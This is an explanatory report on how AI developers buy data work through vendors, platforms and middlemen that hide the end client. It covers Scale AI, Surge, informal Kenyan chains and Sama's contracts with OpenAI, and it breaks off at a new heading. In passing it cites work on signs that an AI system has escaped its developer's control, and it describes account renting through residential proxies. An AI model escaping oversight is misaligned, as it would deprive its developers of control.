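# Subcontracting chains and offshore annotation firms that hide the end client in AI data work

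## How AI companies buy human data work, and why the buyer's identity matters

Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling, writing, checking or grading the material developers use to train and test AI systems. AI companies rarely employ the people who do it. They buy the work from outside firms, which may subcontract it, so an order can pass through several companies and countries before it reaches a worker. The end client is the organisation that uses the data to build its AI system. Every firm, platform or person between the end client and the worker is an intermediary.

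### What data workers do

Annotation is the labelling part of data work. For example, a worker draws boxes around the cars and pedestrians in street photographs, and a driving system trained on many of these photographs learns to find them itself. Some labelling takes expert knowledge. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions X-rays that radiologists label for medical diagnosis. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes workers who sort and annotate material to teach a model to write an autopsy report. Other workers make the raw material themselves. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes people selling selfies, footage of their homes and pictures of their identity documents.

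Chatbots created a new kind of data work, in which workers score or rank a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that people score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, Silva reported that workers increasingly keep testing chatbots after release, checking for false answers or for instructions that could help someone do harm.

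More recent work is like writing an exam. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya, who took a job through the American platform Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. One task took hours. AI companies pay for this because a computer can check on its own whether code runs but can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement that way, so professionals have to write the criteria.

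### Agents and the environments that train them

Developers now also buy tasks with marking criteria for agents. In policy debates, a tool is an AI system that answers or classifies on request, while an agent pursues a goal over many steps by acting in software or in the world. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find agents on their staff's computers, defines an agent as software that can reach a language model, runs a loop turning the model's output into actions, and has the means to carry them out, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. The result of each action goes back to the model, which then chooses the next one.

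Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main ways to train a model. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task is the instruction the model receives, and the grader is a test or rubric. The model works in an RL environment, which is a simulated workspace such as a copied website or a code repository.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices. The task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom place in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the final answer. Another example is a code repository, where the model has to fix a bug and the grader runs the repository's tests. A copied spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often supports just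 one. Vendors often sell environments and tasks together. They include Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, so an order for agent training can go to the same firm as an order for ranked chatbot answers.

### The chain from developer to worker

In a simple chain, an AI developer contracts with a vendor, an intermediary that sells data work or training environments. The vendor then uses a platform or local subcontractor that deals with the workers. Each level is a tier, counting down from the developer, who is the end client. The vendor is therefore the tier-one vendor, and a subcontractor it hires is at tier two.

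Real chains can be shorter or much longer. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a short one, in which Meta engaged Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi, and Sama employed the Kenyan workers itself. Arends also reports longer chains, in which contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, and workers seek answers from firms that may not even have an office.

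The intermediary a worker deals with is usually either an outsourcing firm or a crowdwork platform. An outsourcing firm employs people, mostly in offices, to do other companies' tasks. The industry calls this business process outsourcing (BPO), and the model, familiar from call centres, is much older than AI. A crowdwork platform is a website that gives tasks to remote workers, usually treating them as independent contractors. According to Silva, it pays them by the task, and only if the client approves the result. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) say the main difference is that people manage the workers at outsourcing firms, while algorithms manage them on platforms. Working with a union of African content moderators, they traced 17 major data-work firms across 43 of the continent's 55 countries, with mostly North American and European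 clients.

The type of intermediary probably affects what a worker can find out. The Nairobi staff on Meta's projects worked in Meta's own software, and one worker said only the time-keeping was Sama's. A contractor at home may see little more than a task page. But the line between the two categories is unclear. Silva counts Appen, a large Australian supplier, as an outsourcing firm, while Dias calls it a data work platform. Scale AI sells to developers as a vendor and also owns Outlier, the platform on which contractors do the tasks, so one corporate group can occupy two tiers.

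### How large the market is

Silva searched media reports, trade union statements and company publications for intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found at least 30. Amazon appears to use the most, with 18, while Google and Microsoft use 15 each. Dias, summarising Silva's map, adds that Appen supplies all of these companies except Google, which ended its contract.

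Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 48 vendor relationships between them, but the map has only 30 firms, so at least nine must serve more than one of the three. A worker who knows which vendor is paying may therefore still be unable to tell which client the work is for.

The field has many more companies than the map shows. Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, lists almost 500 firms in AI data collection and labelling. Arends quotes a market research firm that valued the annotation and labelling market at $1.2 billion in 2024, while Hovde, writing in September 2025, puts each leading AI lab's spending on this work at roughly $1 billion a year. The two figures cannot measure the same market unless spending multiplied within months.

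Silva's map is, as she says, "likely incomplete". The big developers generally do not disclose their vendors, and Scale AI did not confirm its relationship with Amazon when SOMO asked. Press and union sources also tend to identify vendors that advertise or have had a labour dispute before they identify others. The sample does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The map is also a poor guide to where the work happens, because 20 of the 30 firms have their headquarters in the United States, while much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. Even a confirmed link between a client and a vendor does not show what the client ordered.

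Amazon both buys and sells data work. In 2005 it launched Mechanical Turk, one of the first large crowdwork platforms. Since 2020 its cloud customers have been able to build human labour into their own systems, using either outside vendors from its marketplace or a workforce that Amazon puts at more than 500,000 contractors. When a task arrives through Amazon, the end client could be Amazon or any of those customers.

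### Why the buyer's identity matters

Much of the research on data-work chains comes from people concerned with labour rights, who care about the client's identity because it affects whom a worker can hold responsible. Silva notes that when workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have argued that their vendors are the employers. Yet a client's decisions quickly affect the workers. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement there. Workers who do not know who the client is can hardly argue that the client shares responsibility.

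The buyer's name also matters because data orders reveal plans. Hovde points out that vendors work closely enough with developers to learn which capabilities the developers are trying to improve. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, Google, whose business was worth some $150 million to Scale AI, moved to cut ties with the company, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's strategy and priorities. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave confidentiality as one reason labs build environments in-house. If a rival can infer a developer's plans from its data orders, a regulator might be able to as well.

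That possibility bears on a family of proposals that would let developers build AI tools but not general autonomous agents:

- Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to close the "gates" to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI and develop trustworthy tools instead.
- Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.
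- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the case for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict AI research based on a model's generality rather than its agency. It would stop research towards more capable general models but would not restrict narrow ones.

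Purchases could help reveal breaches of a rule that permits AI tools but forbids agents. A company that builds only tools has little obvious use for a copy of an office suite and thousands of graded, multi-step tasks. If it buys them in bulk, it may well be training an agent. Current buying habits offer some support for this inference. One employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarking (testing a model rather than training it) by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. If that guess is right, more than nine in ten of these requests are for training.

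The ratio would not hold under a ban, though, because lawful developers would stop ordering environments for agent training and might order more for testing, to check that their tools had not picked up an agent's skills. A purchase would then be a reason to make inquiries, but far from proof.

The literature on verifying AI agreements partly covers this idea, but mostly in relation to hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says covert projects might leave a substantial money trail, and suggests examining purchases of raw materials, chips and data-centre components. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers financial and procurement intelligence very well suited to uncovering hidden training because the equipment is so expensive, at roughly $441 million for an illicit model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, one of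 Meta's large models. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) includes unusual shifts in a lab's hiring, procurement or research among its warning signs, but these are meant to detect an AI system escaping its developer's control.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 verification mechanisms, from whistleblowers to sting operations. It includes financial intelligence as a way to spot chip rentals and hiring, and it describes RL environments as valuable data that governments might want to stop from spreading. It does not list purchases of training data as a signal.

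Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) come closest in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, where they argue that private deals with data vendors are currently untraceable and that this could let someone develop an unsafe model covertly. They propose that vendors, like banks, be required to verify and record who their customers are, at least for transactions above a certain size. The idea that such records could help catch forbidden agent training is an inference from their proposal, and it is less secure than the argument about chips. As they stress, data is easy to hide because, unlike computing power, it needs hardly any physical infrastructure to store or send.

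### Two questions to ask at every tier

A purchase counts as evidence only if an inspector can connect it to a buyer and a purpose. The inspector therefore has to establish who at each tier of the chain knows the client's name and who knows the end use, meaning what the finished data is for. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, would require American vendors to find out before a sale who actually owns the customer and what the data will train. Dagher wants to keep the data from Chinese labs, but an inspector looking for agent training would need the same facts.

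A person can know who the client is without knowing what the work is for, or the reverse. Sama's night-shift workers in Nairobi knew that they were working for Meta, and knew enough about the product to connect a Swedish newspaper's report on Meta's camera glasses with their task queues suddenly emptying. Katya knew neither the client nor the purpose. Her managers at Mercor spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The environment companies in Barber and Denain's interviews sold to labs directly but did not always see how the labs used the product. One founder thought it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers were doing reinforcement learning and how much they were producing worked examples for a model to copy. This uncertainty exists even at tier one, where the vendor has a contract with the customer, so a rule that only made vendors record their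 customers' names would not remove it.

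## How platforms and middlemen keep the client's name from workers

Workers usually know less about a project than the vendor that holds the contract, and vendors deliberately keep it that way. Journalists have looked most closely at Scale AI, the San Francisco vendor that owns Outlier and an older platform, Remotasks. Scale uses overlapping methods to hide the client's name, so a worker who got past one of them might still not learn it.

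### A separate brand for workers

Scale sold data work to AI developers under its own name but recruited many of the workers through Remotasks, a website offering small paid jobs to anyone fluent in English. Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world for *AI Is a Lot of Work*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, whom he calls Joe, had run Remotasks training courses in a Nairobi office building for 50 new recruits every two weeks, but didn't know that Remotasks belonged to Scale until Dzieza told him. Neither company's website mentioned the other.

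Workers who knew only the separate name, Remotasks, had no starting point for identifying the client. Scale's customers included OpenAI and the US military, so a worker who knew that Scale was behind a task could at least have listed possible clients.

Scale AI said in a public statement, *Scale and Remotasks* (September 2023), that it set up Remotasks as a separate platform "to protect customer confidentiality". It did not explain why protecting its customers' names meant keeping its own name off the platform.

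Surge AI, another large vendor, appears to have used several brands at once. Dzieza spoke to nine people, most of them in the United States, who had been doing surveys or small jobs on other sites when they received invitations to Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech, Gethybrid.io or similar websites. Taskup's site was little more than a navy background with one line of text about getting paid. All three sites appeared to belong to Surge, whose customers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny the connection, and said the company was secretive because its clients demanded it. Using several brands probably also makes it harder for workers to find each other, since people on different sites may not realise they work for the same vendor.

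### Code names and very small tasks

Remotasks gave its projects meaningless names such as Pillbox Bratwurst, Crab Generation and Whale Segment. When Dzieza signed up as a worker, he found training courses called Glue Swimsuit and Poster Macadamia. He chose one called GFD Chunking, which involved labelling clothes in social media photographs. The instructions ran to 43 printed pages and included rules such as counting a shirt reflected in a mirror as a shirt but not counting flippers as shoes. Dzieza reports nothing in them about who wanted the labels. According to Fast Company Middle East, Scale has reportedly given code names to client companies as well, which would let managers and contractors discuss a customer without using its name.

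Workers often can't tell a project's purpose from the work itself, because each sees such a small piece. Code names would achieve little if they could. Victor, who joined Remotasks as a university student in Nairobi, once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds without knowing why. Such labels could be used in a fitness app, animation software or a system for watching crowds. Other workers judged whether distorted speech came from a robot or a human, or photographed themselves with a blank expression, then grinning, then wearing a motorcycle helmet. Dzieza considers this extreme division of labour crucial to the secrecy, because workers don't know enough to give anything away even if they want to.

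The work was probably divided up mainly for practical reasons rather than for secrecy. Even a buyer with nothing to hide would probably order small, uniform tasks, because they are easy to price and check, and a vendor can spread them over thousands of people at short notice.

How well the client's identity stays hidden also depends on the kind of work. Anyone who draws boxes around cyclists in street footage can guess that the client is building a self-driving car. Chatbot workers can learn even more, because they use the product. Anna, a Remotasks worker in Texas, joined a project code-named Dolphin with 1,500 others and spent her days talking to a chatbot and choosing the better of two answers. She asked it about its purpose and learned that it was Sparrow, made by Google DeepMind. Dzieza met several other workers who learned their client's name by asking a chatbot for its maker's terms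 of service.

Larger tasks do not always reveal the client, though. Katya, who worked through Mercor, spent hours on a single task without learning the client's name. She was writing the material from scratch, so she did not need access to the client's product. Work on environments for agents may resemble hers more than Anna's in this respect, since a person can write a task and its grader without using the model that will attempt the task.

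### Managers who do not answer

A worker who can't identify the client from the task can try asking a manager. *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024), an article in the American business magazine Inc., shows that this could be difficult at Remotasks. It describes Bulba Ice, a project in which Remotasks offered small-business owners up to $700 for each set of data about their trade. Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, submitted sales totals, types of appointment and examples of her stock. Remotasks accepted three of her first five datasets and paid her $2,100. She then spent a weekend preparing 37 more but received nothing for them.

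Remotasks had told the owners that it would pay only for datasets the client accepted, but they did not know who the client was. When the money stopped, they could not ask the client for its reasons or check that it had seen their work. Some also feared that the client would use their figures to build a product and market it back to them, or sell the data to competitors, and without a name they could not judge how likely that was.

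More than a thousand workers shared a Slack channel with a single manager. When Remotasks abruptly halted the project in March 2024, workers filled the channel with questions. The manager, who spoke to Inc. anonymously, had instructions not to reply and watched the messages arrive for about two weeks. One participant estimated that at least 50 people lost access to the channel after complaining. Scale told Inc. that unexpectedly high interest had slowed its reviews and that it had paid in full for all eligible datasets. Several participants disputed this.

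Futurism later described a Scale programme called "Bulba Experts", which trained Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Its report drew on internal Scale documents that Inc. obtained. The shared code word and matching dates suggest that Google was also the client for Bulba Ice, but Scale could have used the word for more than one customer.

### Non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can stop workers from putting together what each of them has learned about the client. One may have seen a brand name in the instructions, another an unusual product, and a third may recognise the style of a particular company's guidelines. Dzieza found that annotators were repeatedly warned not to discuss their jobs with anyone, including friends and co-workers.

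Such warnings only partly work. Victor and many others used unofficial WhatsApp groups to tell each other which tasks were worth doing, and held impromptu video calls to show newcomers how to do them. But most of the workers Dzieza interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing their accounts, which may matter more to platform workers than the threat of a lawsuit.

Researchers seldom see the agreements. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained two by helping former content moderators, who had screened posts on social networks, request their files under European data protection law. The moderators had worked in Kenya and Nigeria. Both agreements came from Sama, the outsourcing firm that worked for Meta in Nairobi. Sama had not given the moderators copies when they signed.

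The terms define confidential information broadly, including information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. The researchers interpret this as barring workers from disclosing their own hours, tasks and performance standards. Workers must keep quiet for five years after they leave, and Sama can seek both money and a court order to enforce their silence. When one of the two workers first requested the file, the copy provided was missing a page containing eight of the agreement's 17 clauses.

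The employment papers also obscured the nature of the work. One Sama worker's file included a "scope of work" that described assisting "our community" and never mentioned content moderation. Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, gave a Kenyan moderator the title of Swahili customer representative. An inspector who relied on job titles would have misunderstood what these people did. Two agreements from one employer can't establish what is normal in the industry, and moderators are not typical of all data workers.

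Freelancers face similar risks on platforms. DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, reads Outlier's terms as making workers cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to claims, which could include claims over breaches of confidentiality. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025) summarizes a 2025 report by the news site Rest of World that contracts also often limit what outsourcing firms may say about the technology companies they serve. These firms might therefore not be free to answer their workers' questions about the client.

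### Remotasks and Outlier by 2026

Scale has since shifted much of its recruitment to Outlier, a brand it launched in 2023 that was at first as obscure as the old one. Nieman Lab interviewed journalists who had begun training AI through Outlier to supplement or replace their reporting income, and none had previously heard of it. In March 2024 Remotasks cut off its workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to Gold, a technology journalist. Tighanimine and colleagues write that Scale left Kenya and Nigeria without warning or paying its workers.

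Both platforms, Remotasks and Outlier, still existed in 2026. In March, Wikipedia's article *Scale AI* listed them as subsidiaries, with Remotasks focusing on computer vision and autonomous vehicles. Outlier was clearly active in April, when The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (2026) described its contractors collecting material from people's personal profiles. In October, Outlier became the subject of five European privacy complaints, EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reported.

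Scale no longer hides that it owns Outlier and Remotasks. In July 2024, Outlier's *Privacy Policy* listed the company as Smart Ecosystem, Inc., a Scale affiliate that few workers would have heard of. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since September of that year, opens with Scale's name and covers both platforms, so a worker who reads it can now identify the vendor.

The policy refers to the client only as a "third-party customer", so workers don't learn who it is. Scale nevertheless reserves the right to give its customers a worker's name, location, education and work history.

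### Informal chains in Kenya

Middlemen can hide a client without the systems Scale uses. For *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models*, a Rest of World article, Dosunmu and Waithira (2025) interviewed ten Kenyan annotators who said they worked for Chinese AI companies. None of them could name the company at the end of the chain, only the middlemen. One of them, Ken, was working at three in the morning, deciding whether short clips of scenes such as waves on a beach and a woman in a yoga pose were in slow motion.

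The middlemen recruited people through Google Forms, an online questionnaire tool that anyone can use without naming a company. They organised the workers into teams on WhatsApp and paid them through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service. The workers had no contracts and did their tasks on web portals that showed outsiders only a login page.

Scale's terms of service and privacy policies give workers and investigators a company name to look up. The Kenyan chains left them hardly anything to look up. An M-Pesa payment can show who sent the money, but the sender is the middleman, and a WhatsApp group can disappear from a worker's phone in seconds. The arrangement must also be cheap to set up, since it needs no office, lawyer or brand.

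The evidence that the clients were Chinese is weaker than the evidence that their names were hidden. The workers inferred the clients' nationality largely from the content they saw, but an American developer that wanted its model to handle Chinese video could also use Chinese-language videos. Clips like Ken's could have come from almost anywhere. The annotators may well be right, and the fact that ten people reached the same conclusion deserves some weight. However, their accounts don't identify any particular company, and ten interviews can't show how common these chains are.

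### When the vendor does not know its workers

Workers can also hide from the companies above them. Platforms pay different rates in different countries, so an account registered in Spain or Canada can earn much more than a Kenyan one for the same work. This has created a market in accounts. In its investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch found people on Facebook and WhatsApp offering to sell or rent Outlier accounts that had already passed the platform's identity checks.

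The reporters first posed as a man in Spain. A contact with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, wanted to open an Outlier account in that man's name and either use it himself or sell it. He connected through a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection elsewhere. This made him look to Outlier like an ordinary user in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day this way. The reporters also paid another seller $100 for a ready-made account but never received it.

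They then posed as a Romanian account holder offering 40 percent of the earnings to someone who would do the tasks. Six people replied from Kenya. One said he had been using a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the pay. Another sent images from an Italian account showing dates and project names. A third said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

AlgorithmWatch did not watch anyone complete a task on a borrowed account, and account sellers have reason to exaggerate. But Dzieza had already met Kenyan workers who used proxies and false identity papers to work as if from other countries. One of them ran several accounts and used ChatGPT to finish tasks faster. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to AI training accounts, some real and some fake. The practice clearly exists, but nobody has measured what share of the work it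 accounts for.

AlgorithmWatch calls the renting out of accounts "chain lengthening" because it adds another tier below the platform. Outlier has no contract with the person at that tier and doesn't know their name. When asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Scale's 2025 policy allows for new selfies and identity checks at regular intervals. These checks should catch permanently transferred accounts more easily than rented ones, because the owner of a rented account can still take the selfie.

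The client may therefore be misinformed as well. Scale may give a customer a worker's details to show that it has confirmed the person's identity, but if the account is rented, those details belong to someone else. An inspector who used the vendor's records to find witnesses could likewise end up questioning an account holder in Canada who had never seen the work.

### Confidentiality or deniability

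Buyers have good commercial reasons for some of this secrecy, since data orders can reveal a developer's plans. People in the industry told Dzieza that buyers demand strict confidentiality, and the work takes so many people that leaks are hard to prevent. A vendor can hardly vet and monitor 100,000 freelancers the way a developer vets its own engineers, so it has reason to tell them as little as possible.

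Google's break with Scale after Meta bought 49 percent of the company shows how seriously developers take the risk. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta paid around $15 billion and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on AI. Although the shares carried no votes, Google, Scale's largest customer, decided to leave. It had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Verdict, and began talks with competing vendors about taking over the work. Google had accounted for about 17 percent of Scale's revenue the year before.

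OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale, but its departure is weaker evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) mentions concerns that Meta would learn about its rivals' projects. However, OpenAI's doubts about Scale went back six to twelve months, to well before the deal, and just after the deal OpenAI's finance chief said the company intended to keep working with Scale.

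Google's exit shows that data orders are sensitive, but it is weaker evidence of a need to keep clients' names from workers. Google was worried about what Scale's new part-owner, Meta, might find out. Code names and split tasks could not prevent that, because Scale knew which projects were Google's. Scale was also sometimes careless with its clients' secrets. Weeks after the Meta deal, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported that Scale had left confidential training materials for three clients in Google Docs that anyone could open.

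Worker groups see another motive for the chain, which is to let clients deny knowledge of what happens at the bottom. The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation, is campaigning against what 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* calls "draconian" non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). CBS News reported that several of the people behind it used to work for Remotasks. Dinika, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Rest of World that when abuses come to light, the intermediaries take the blame rather than the technology companies that benefit from the labour. Tighanimine and colleagues likewise argue that NDAs can help client companies shed responsibility for conditions at their subcontractors.

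Confidentiality alone would explain the missing client name, the code names and a ban on discussing the content of tasks, since a cautious company would want all three even if it treated every worker well. A hidden client name is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. An inspector looking for forbidden agent training would find the same secrecy around thousands of lawful orders.

The separate brand is harder to justify. Hiding Scale's name made the client only slightly harder to guess, since Scale served most of the large developers at once. Scale now names itself as the owner of both platforms but still doesn't tell workers who its customers are, so it evidently can keep their names confidential without hiding its own. Scale might reply that it had nothing left to protect once its link to the platforms became public in 2023.

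Some of the other practices have little to do with protecting a developer's plans. Sama's agreement appears to cover moderators' working hours, though a rival could learn nothing about a model from these. Confidentiality did not require Sama to withhold copies of what its workers had signed, or Remotasks to leave questions about late pay unanswered. It also does not explain the absence of contracts in the Kenyan chains, because a contract can leave out the client and still state who the employer is, what the job pays and where to complain.

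Those practices make it easier to avoid responsibility, but the intermediary benefits most obviously. Sama's agreement protects Sama, and a middleman who signs no contracts avoids an employer's costs and obligations, whoever the client is. Neither the journalists nor the researchers quote a client asking for these arrangements to escape liability, though a client may not need to ask, since it gets much of the benefit either way.

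## The Sama contracts with OpenAI: a known client and an order that changed

Sama, the outsourcing firm whose non-disclosure agreements bound moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, also labelled text for OpenAI between November 2021 and March 2022. OpenAI contracted directly with Sama, which employed the workers, and at least some of them knew who the client was. Problems arose when OpenAI's order changed and Sama did not catch the change in its checks.

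Most of the evidence comes from one investigation for TIME magazine. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI and on anonymous interviews with four Sama employees.

### Three contracts for labelled text

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on text scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Even a team of hundreds would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand, so OpenAI decided to train a second AI system to recognise toxic text, using examples that people had labelled. This filter could check a chatbot's answers before users saw them and help remove toxic passages from the training data of later models.

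The companies signed three contracts in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams, which labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence respectively. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The junior labellers who made up most of the teams took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, while the senior ones who checked their work could earn up to $2. Sama disputed much of this:

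| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

The two sides may have been counting different workers, since Sama would not say which jobs earned the most. Their monthly figures are closer. Workers described a basic salary of $170 plus a bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material, and the African technology site Condia quotes a later statement in which Sama put monthly pay at $210 to $323. Even at Sama's highest hourly figure, OpenAI paid more than three times what the worker received. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of team leaders and quality analysts.

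OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023) reports that OpenAI also believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. If OpenAI meant the workers, it had mistaken Sama's fee for their wage. A client can evidently contract directly with the firm that employs the workers and still know little about their conditions.

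### What the labellers knew about the client

One labeller certainly knew the client while the project was running. In early March 2022, she couldn't decide whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence because a character's consent was ambiguous. The documents that Perrigo saw record her request to OpenAI's researchers for guidance but no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. She knew whom to ask, unlike the Remotasks workers whose only manager had instructions not to reply.

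It is unclear when Sama told the labellers about OpenAI, or whether it told all of them. Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the project, joined Sama in 2021 and first labelled laser scans of streets for self-driving cars. When that work ended, Sama moved him to work on OpenAI's models. Kantrowitz does not say how or when Mathenge learned the client's name.

The labellers probably learned little from their contracts. In 2023 several former workers, including Mathenge's colleague Mophat Okinyi, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate both companies. They had worked on temporary contracts from Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, according to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*. Condia quotes their complaint that these contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". The complaint is about how the work was described, so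 it does not establish whether the contracts named OpenAI.

The workers' later statements can also mislead readers about what they knew at the time. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* quotes their petition, which refers to "the contract of training ChatGPT". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after Sama's last delivery, so the labellers could hardly have known which product would contain their work, though they may well have understood that they were helping to build a filter.

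People outside the two companies had little chance of finding out. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) found few regulations that would require an AI company to disclose where its datasets come from. Sama did advertise some customers, and claimed to have worked with a quarter of the Fortune 500, including Google, Walmart and Ford.

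A vendor's own client list is a poor guide, though, because clients can ask to be removed. In February 2022, after TIME published an exposé about Sama's moderation work for Facebook, the Lufthansa subsidiary zeroG asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website. Sama complied, and zeroG later ended the relationship. The public learned of the OpenAI contracts only in January 2023, ten months after the last delivery, from the internal documents and interviews in Perrigo's article.

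### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project. Sama had previously labelled text that OpenAI supplied, but now it was to collect sexual and violent images and deliver them to OpenAI. That month it sent a sample batch of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. The sum equals exactly 63 hours at $12.50, so Sama may have charged the same hourly rate as for the text.

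A billing document listed the images under OpenAI's internal codes. "C4" meant child sexual abuse. "C3" included rape, bestiality and sexual slavery, and "V3" meant graphic depictions of death, violence or serious injury. Some of the images were illegal under American law.

The companies explained this differently. Sama said that its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. Sama's East African team then alerted the executives, who ended the pilot immediately and gave notice that they would cancel all of Sama's other work for OpenAI.

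OpenAI called the attempt to collect C4 images a miscommunication. It said it had never intended anyone to collect them, that its filters did not need them, and that it had told Sama so as soon as it heard of the attempt. It also said it had not opened the content and so could not confirm whether any of it was C4.

Neither company's account fully matches the documents. Sama may have acted quickly once its executives knew, but by then it had already delivered a batch with some images marked C4. OpenAI first confirmed that it had received images in several categories, including C4, and then said it could not tell whether it had received any C4 images. It may have taken the categories in its first statement from Sama's labels. The additional instructions would probably show what OpenAI asked for, but Perrigo's article gives only Sama's description of them.

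Sama admitted that the staff working with OpenAI "did not vet the request through the proper channels", and they lost their jobs after a review. "The request" could mean the whole pilot, in which case Sama took on the work without a proper check. It could also mean the later instructions, in which case Sama may have checked the agreement but not the message that changed it. The second reading is somewhat more likely because Sama insisted that the agreement itself was unobjectionable.

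Afterwards Sama introduced what it called new sales vetting policies and guardrails. Sales vetting normally happens before a customer signs. This case called for another check when new instructions came mid-project, and Sama did not say whether the new policies would require one.

Checks on the customer's identity would not have helped, because Sama knew its customer was OpenAI. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would make vendors verify their customers at least for larger transactions, and $787.50 would fall below almost any threshold. If Sama described the agreement accurately, it would also have looked harmless. The bill contained evidence, but an inspector would have needed to know what OpenAI's codes meant.

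An inspector in a case like this would therefore need the instructions and delivery records as well as the contract. The same may apply to agent training, where a vendor that had agreed to write tasks for testing a model could later receive instructions to adapt them for training, without any change to the contract or the customer's name. This is an inference from a single case about images, and nothing in that case suggests that OpenAI was trying to disguise an order.

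The purpose of the images also remains uncertain. OpenAI said only that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer. It also builds software that generates images, so a plausible guess is that the images were for a filter on that software. The text that Sama's workers labelled for OpenAI in the same month had a clearer purpose, which was to build a toxicity detector.

### Several reasons for one cancellation

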